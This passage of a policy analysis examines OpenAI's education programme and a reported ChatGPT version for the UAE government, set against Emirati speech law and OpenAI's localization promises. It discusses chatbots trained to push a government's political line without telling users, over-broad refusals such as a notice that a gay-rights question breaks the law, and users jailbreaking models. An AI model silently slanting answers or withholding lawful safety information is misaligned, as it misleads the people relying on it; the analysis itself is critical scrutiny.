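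The working group also lists the obvious alternative, an Estonian-built app, as a risk, because it could be lower in quality and less secure than a foreign cloud service. The other risks include price increases, data breaches, change fatigue among teachers and a weaker relationship between teachers and students. The foundation replies that these are scenarios rather than predictions, and that it should reassess them regularly. Some people who send it feedback ask for an outright ban, which Visak rejects as unrealistic because students can easily get AI elsewhere.

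### Other countries in the education programme

On 21 January 2026, OpenAI launched a wider programme for this kind of work, called Education for Countries, as a branch of OpenAI for Countries. According to OpenAI's *Introducing OpenAI's Education for Countries* (2026), the programme offers governments and university groups customizable tools, research on learning outcomes, training and a network of partners. The first eight partners were Estonia, Greece, Italy's Conference of University Rectors, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago, and the United Arab Emirates. Singapore joined in May.

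Few of the other countries have announced anything as specific as the Estonian app. According to OpenAI's May update, more than a million students in Jordan have used an AI education assistant called Siraj. Singapore's education ministry and its government technology agency are building tools with OpenAI's support, including some to help students learn their mother tongues. Kazakhstan's reported progress is a national rollout of ChatGPT Edu and training for 84,000 educators, while Slovakia's is mostly time saved by university staff. The update's item on Greece is about start-ups rather than schools.

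Other governments may find Estonia's approach difficult to copy. In Education Technology Society's *Is Estonia leading the world with school AI?*, Emanuele Bardone, a researcher at the University of Tartu, discusses why. Estonia had its own programme, researchers who could specify the behaviour they wanted, and an ethics centre that published its objections. The May update reports no school adaptation in the United Arab Emirates, where the planned local version of ChatGPT is for the government.

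## The United Arab Emirates: a version for a government that restricts speech

On 6 February 2026, the news site Semafor reported that OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology conglomerate, on a version of ChatGPT for the Emirati government. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) punishes several kinds of political speech, and some of Semafor's sources expected the new version to take that into account. No announcement of a release had been found by early December 2026, so this version can only be judged from Semafor's description and OpenAI's general rules.

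### What Semafor reported

In *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, Semafor's technology editor, Reed Albergotti (2026), reported differing accounts from his sources. Unnamed OpenAI officials said the version was for use by the UAE government. People familiar with the matter said OpenAI and G42 were tuning it to accommodate the local language, political outlook and speech restrictions. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. Albergotti added, without citing anyone, that the partners were still working out the details, and that the chatbot would probably speak the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content.

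OpenAI has therefore confirmed little beyond who the customer is. The claim about the monarchy's line comes from a single anonymous source and describes what the UAE wanted, which OpenAI may have refused. It still deserves some weight, because the source had worked on the project and other people also mentioned political outlook. The stage of the project is also uncertain. Semafor's headline describes OpenAI as "in talks", while the article describes it as already working on the project. The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products* calls this a "deal", although Semafor had not reported a signed agreement.

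OpenAI planned to adapt an existing model through post-training. According to a person familiar with the technique, small adjustments can improve a model's command of a dialect by making better use of language samples in its original training data. Improving the model's Emirati Arabic therefore does not require changing how it handles politics. If the chatbot follows the monarchy's political line, somebody probably requested that separately.

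The ordinary ChatGPT would stay available in the UAE. Albergotti wrote that it would work much as it does elsewhere, except that OpenAI would adapt it where Emirati law prohibits content and would tell users when a restriction applied. OpenAI published its statement on localization the same day, with a similar promise to mark omissions. The statement did not mention the UAE or discuss a version built for a government's own use.

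Issandr Amrani (2026), who reposted the article on the Arabist blog, thought it odd that the UAE was not relying on its own language models, even if they are less advanced. G42 itself helped build one, the Arabic model Jais. Semafor's explanation, which seems right, is that only the United States and China can produce models as capable as those behind ChatGPT. But the UAE could already use its own models to build a chatbot that took any political line it liked. From OpenAI it would get a much better model and a name that many people trust. The name could make a slanted answer more persuasive than the same answer from a chatbot known to belong to the state.

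### G42, OpenAI and the Emirati state

G42's chair, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE president's brother, the government's national security adviser and the head of the country's largest sovereign wealth fund. *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, a report by researchers from the Washington think tank CSIS and others who visited the country in late 2024, describes G42's leadership and the government as deeply interwoven. If G42 asked OpenAI to change ChatGPT, it would be hard to tell whether the request came from the company or the government.

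Emirati money also matters to OpenAI. MGX, an investment company that G42 helped to found and Sheikh Tahnoon heads, was one of the first four equity funders of Stargate, the data centre project in the United States. In October 2025, according to Albergotti, MGX bought OpenAI shares in a sale that valued OpenAI at $500 billion. The sellers were existing shareholders, so the money did not go to OpenAI. But in February 2026 Sam Altman was looking for another $50 billion, and Albergotti thought Abu Dhabi might again be crucial.

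The UAE was also the first partner in OpenAI for Countries. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, published in May 2025, announced a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi with G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. OpenAI expected the first 200 megawatts to go live in 2026 and said the UAE would also invest in Stargate in the United States. It said the UAE would be the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide", meaning that people across the country would have access to its technology. The announcement did not mention adapting ChatGPT to Emirati law or politics. OpenAI described the programme as "rooted in democratic values", while CSIS calls the UAE a nondemocratic country.

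All this gives the UAE ways to pressure OpenAI, though there is no evidence that it has used them to change ChatGPT's answers. The dependence is also mutual, since Abu Dhabi needs American permission to import advanced chips and evidently wants better models than its own.

The state's record on surveillance raises a separate concern. CSIS cites a January 2025 Wired article on how the government and DarkMatter, a state-controlled firm, used covert hacking and mass surveillance for years to monitor journalists, human rights activists and opponents. DarkMatter was dissolved after a scandal in 2019, and G42 reportedly absorbed large parts of it. Chatbot records would interest anyone doing such surveillance, because people tell chatbots things they would not post in public. The National reported in November 2025 that OpenAI's business, education and developer customers could now store their data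 inside the UAE. Local storage could make the records easier to demand, though it is not evidence that officials read anyone's conversations.

### Developments since February 2026

OpenAI's work in the UAE has grown considerably since Semafor's report. According to Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026), Altman met the crown prince of Abu Dhabi on 2 November 2026, and the crown prince then watched the signing of four agreements. Two bring OpenAI's models to the state oil company ADNOC and to Mubadala, a sovereign investor. The other two concern government more directly.

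The first is the Machine-Readable Government initiative, which converts a set of Abu Dhabi's policies and regulations into a form that AI systems can process. The systems then help officials check applications for permits and certificates. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a pilot is already running on food imports and that the models run on chips in Emirati data centres. Officials make the final decisions and can trace each assessment back to the rule behind it. Nobody could trace a political slant from post-training in the same way.

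The second is a five-year agreement between OpenAI and Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, to spread OpenAI's models in government, business and education. If the version Semafor described still exists, this agreement would be an obvious place for it. Neither account mentions an Emirati dialect, a political line or content restrictions, but this is weak evidence that they are absent, because Gulf News printed a text from the state news agency WAM and Stanciuc also relied on official statements. *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026) cites a senior Abu Dhabi official who dates the partnership to early 2026. The timing fits Semafor's report, but nothing else connects the partnership to it.

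The federal government has set up its own platform, FedAI, where ministries and agencies can build and run AI systems on government infrastructure. Wamda's *Arabic.AI joins UAE government's FedAI ecosystem as founding partner* (2026) names six of the first 17 partners, including Microsoft, Google Cloud and the Emirati company Arabic.AI, which makes its own Arabic language models. OpenAI is not among the six. The partners behind the special ChatGPT may have dropped it, folded it into the five-year agreement or begun using it privately.

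### Emirati law on online speech

The broadest relevant law is the UAE government's *Federal Decree-Law No. (34) of 2021 On Countering Rumors and Cybercrimes*. Its definition of "illegal content" covers anything whose circulation in the country would harm the state's security, interests or friendly relations with other countries, or reduce public confidence in how any government authority does its job. The definition does not require the content to be false, and the law has a separate term for false data. An accurate account of a ministry's failures could therefore count as illegal content.

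The authorities can order people to correct or remove such content, and can order an "information network broker", which includes social networks and search engines, to cut off users' access to it. If other measures fail, they can have internet providers block a whole website. ChatGPT resembles a search engine when it looks something up on the web, but it fits the definition less well when it answers from its training alone. It is also unclear whether an answer to one person counts as circulation. Lawmakers wrote these definitions the year before ChatGPT appeared, so a regulator or court would have to decide.

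People who spread false news face criminal penalties. When the news turns public opinion against a state authority, the minimum penalty is two years' detention and a fine of AED 200,000 (about $54,000), according to Mondaq's *Navigating UAE's Cyber Law*. The law also applies to some offences committed outside the country, as Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Decree-Law No. 34 on Countering Rumors and Cybercrimes enters into force* notes.

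A second set of rules concerns the media. Under a 2023 law, media activity includes producing or circulating digital content, even free of charge, according to the UAE government's *Media regulation* page. The UAE government's *Regulation of Administrative Violations and Penalties* (2025) lists the fines for breaking the content standards:

| Violation | Fine in dirhams (AED), by severity |
|---|---|
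| Disrespecting God, Islam or other beliefs | 100,000 to 1,000,000 |
| Disrespecting the system of governance, its symbols or its institutions | 50,000 to 500,000 |
| Disrespecting the state's domestic or foreign policies | 50,000 to 500,000 |
| Undermining society's prevailing values | 20,000 to 100,000 |
| Violating public decency or promoting "destructive ideologies" | 25,000 to 100,000 |

The fine doubles if the offender repeats the violation within a year, under the UAE government's *Cabinet Resolution of 2025 Regarding the Administrative Violations and Penalties* (2025). Whether these rules cover a chatbot is also uncertain. The fines would matter little to OpenAI, since even the largest is about $272,000. Blocking is a more serious threat. The telecoms regulator can require the two licensed internet providers, Etisalat and Du, to block online content, which would be embarrassing and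 expensive for a company that promised to bring ChatGPT to the whole country.

The breadth of these laws matters because OpenAI's rules allow localization to change the substance of an answer when the law requires it. This exception would affect only a few answers in a country with a few narrow speech offences, but UAE officials could invoke it against almost any criticism of the government. OpenAI would then have to decide which of their demands the law actually required.

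### The global version: a question about gay rights

Semafor illustrated OpenAI's plan for the global version with a hypothetical country that prohibits the promotion of LGBTQ+ content. A user there who asks about gay rights might get a message that the request violates the law. The article did not say this was already happening or that the country was the UAE. The Emirati table of fines does not mention LGBTQ+ content, although a regulator could try to apply its items on prevailing values, public decency or destructive ideologies.

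OpenAI's consumer commitments apply to this version, so ChatGPT should stay objective except where the law prevents it. How much the law prevents depends on what the user asks. Only a very broad reading of a ban on promotion would cover a list of countries that recognize same-sex marriage. The ban might cover the best arguments for gay rights, and it plainly covers help with wording a leaflet for a demonstration.

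The message Semafor imagined is a complete refusal to answer. Under OpenAI's written promise, ChatGPT should state in its answer what type of information is missing and why, so it could still answer the rest of the question. A complete refusal with an explanation might also satisfy the promise, and OpenAI did not commit to leaving out only what the law requires. It has some reason to leave out more, because a refusal does it very little harm, while an answer that offends a regulator could lead to a fine or a block.

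The wording of the notice also matters, because users who are told that their request violates the law may think they have done something illegal. In a country with severe penalties for speech, they might well stop asking. A notice that information is missing because of local law would instead describe a restriction on ChatGPT.

Some questions about gay rights concern people's safety. A young man might ask whether he could be arrested for going on a date, or where to find help after threats from his family. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes a commitment to give people easy access to safety-critical information. Unlike the commitment on localization, it has no exception for legal compliance. OpenAI also promises further transparency about changes made because of local law, "especially when it could implicate people's fundamental human rights". These commitments suggest that ChatGPT should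 answer both of his questions even if it refuses to write the leaflet. OpenAI has not explained what it would do if a government disagreed.

### The government version

The consumer commitments probably do not apply to the version for the Emirati government, because it would be an organizational deployment like the student app in Estonia. In that case, users would not have to be told when information is omitted. The red-line principles still apply, so the government would not be allowed to use the chatbot for persecution, mass surveillance or manipulation.

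Much depends on who the users are. Semafor's sources did not specify whether "for use by the country's government" meant a tool for civil servants or a chatbot through which ministries serve the public.

A political line may be fairly ordinary in a chatbot for civil servants. The UAE claims three small Gulf islands that Iran has controlled since 1971. A diplomat drafting a speech would expect the foreign ministry's chatbot to call them Emirati, much as a company's assistant uses the company's own terms. The government already gives its employees guidelines on how to express opinions on social media without harming its reputation, so a cautious chatbot would hardly surprise them. But the same diplomat also has to prepare for negotiations. A chatbot that left out Iran's arguments would do that badly, and the government would mostly be misleading itself.

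The case is much more serious if the users are members of the public. Someone might ask a government chatbot about the 2013 mass trial of 94 government critics and receive only the official account, in the familiar style of ChatGPT. They may not know that the government requested this, or that the ordinary version would answer differently. Comparing the two versions would help, but in the UAE the ordinary version may also omit information because of local law.

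A political line trained into the model seems harder to reconcile with the Model Spec than the same line in a ministry's written instructions. OpenAI allows developers to override the objectivity principle by explicit instruction, so a ministry could write "give the official position on the islands." Post-training would instead incline the model to give that position without any instruction, and OpenAI would have created the inclination itself.

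OpenAI could reply that its ban on localization overriding its rules covers only consumer products, which implies that localization may override them elsewhere. OpenAI's promise not to compromise objectivity through system messages is similarly limited to "first-party deployments like ChatGPT" and does not mention post-training. It is hard to tell whether a chatbot that OpenAI adapts, G42 helps to build and a government supplies to its users is a consumer product or a first-party deployment. OpenAI could remove most of the doubt by stating publicly whether it will train a model to follow a political line at a government's request.

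### The censorship objection

As Albergotti points out, American technology companies have removed content at governments' request for years, and Facebook, Google and Apple all did so before OpenAI. The usual defence is that a company must obey local law to operate in a country, and that people are better off with a restricted service than none. This is a reasonable defence of the global ChatGPT, because Emiratis would keep a very capable chatbot and OpenAI would tell them when it had left out part of an answer because of the law.

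The defence is much weaker for the government version. No Emirati law in the texts above obliges OpenAI to supply a chatbot that supports the monarchy, so OpenAI would be providing one as a commercial service. Arguing for the government also differs from removing criticism, because readers who get a fluent and apparently complete answer have no particular reason to look elsewhere, as they might if they noticed a gap. The Decoder raises the concern that even small changes to cultural narratives can have lasting effects, because AI-generated text reaches every part of society. Since this would be one of the first localized versions, other governments would probably ask for the same terms.

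OpenAI's answer, as far as it has given one, is its red lines and the continued availability of ordinary ChatGPT. The red line on manipulation is the most relevant. Whether it would stop a localized version from promoting a government's political line depends on how OpenAI defines manipulation, and the company has a commercial interest in defining it narrowly. Ordinary ChatGPT is useful as an alternative only to people who know they need one.

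Albergotti is less worried, arguing that governments will find AI models much harder to control than social media. Models are somewhat unpredictable, so a restriction that works today may fail tomorrow, and users can "jailbreak" them by wording requests to get around the restrictions. People can also switch to open models, some of them small enough to run on a phone, and dissidents could distribute versions whose answers question authoritarian rulers. He adds that OpenAI and Anthropic will get plenty of business from people who use AI for everyday work rather than for politically sensitive questions.

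He is probably right that a determined user will get an uncensored answer. But a chatbot's operator can change the answers for everybody at once, while a social media censor has to find posts by millions of authors one by one. Jailbreaking also requires users to suspect that something is missing. The unpredictability that makes a chatbot hard to censor also makes a slant harder for users to recognize.

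Open models are a real alternative, but they carry the influence of whoever trained them. The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek became known in early 2025 for declining to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, and its open models show some of the same behavior. Running a model at home also takes some skill, and distributing one that mocks the rulers would be risky under the laws described above. Under the cybercrime law, anyone who disguises their internet address to commit or hide a crime faces a fine of at least AED 500,000, temporary imprisonment or both.

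Albergotti's point about everyday work may weaken his own argument. People who never ask political questions still ask for news summaries, homework help and background for a report, and the answers can easily contain political claims. These users have little reason to install another model or compare answers. A government that wanted to shape public opinion would care more about them than about the few dissidents who can get around its controls.
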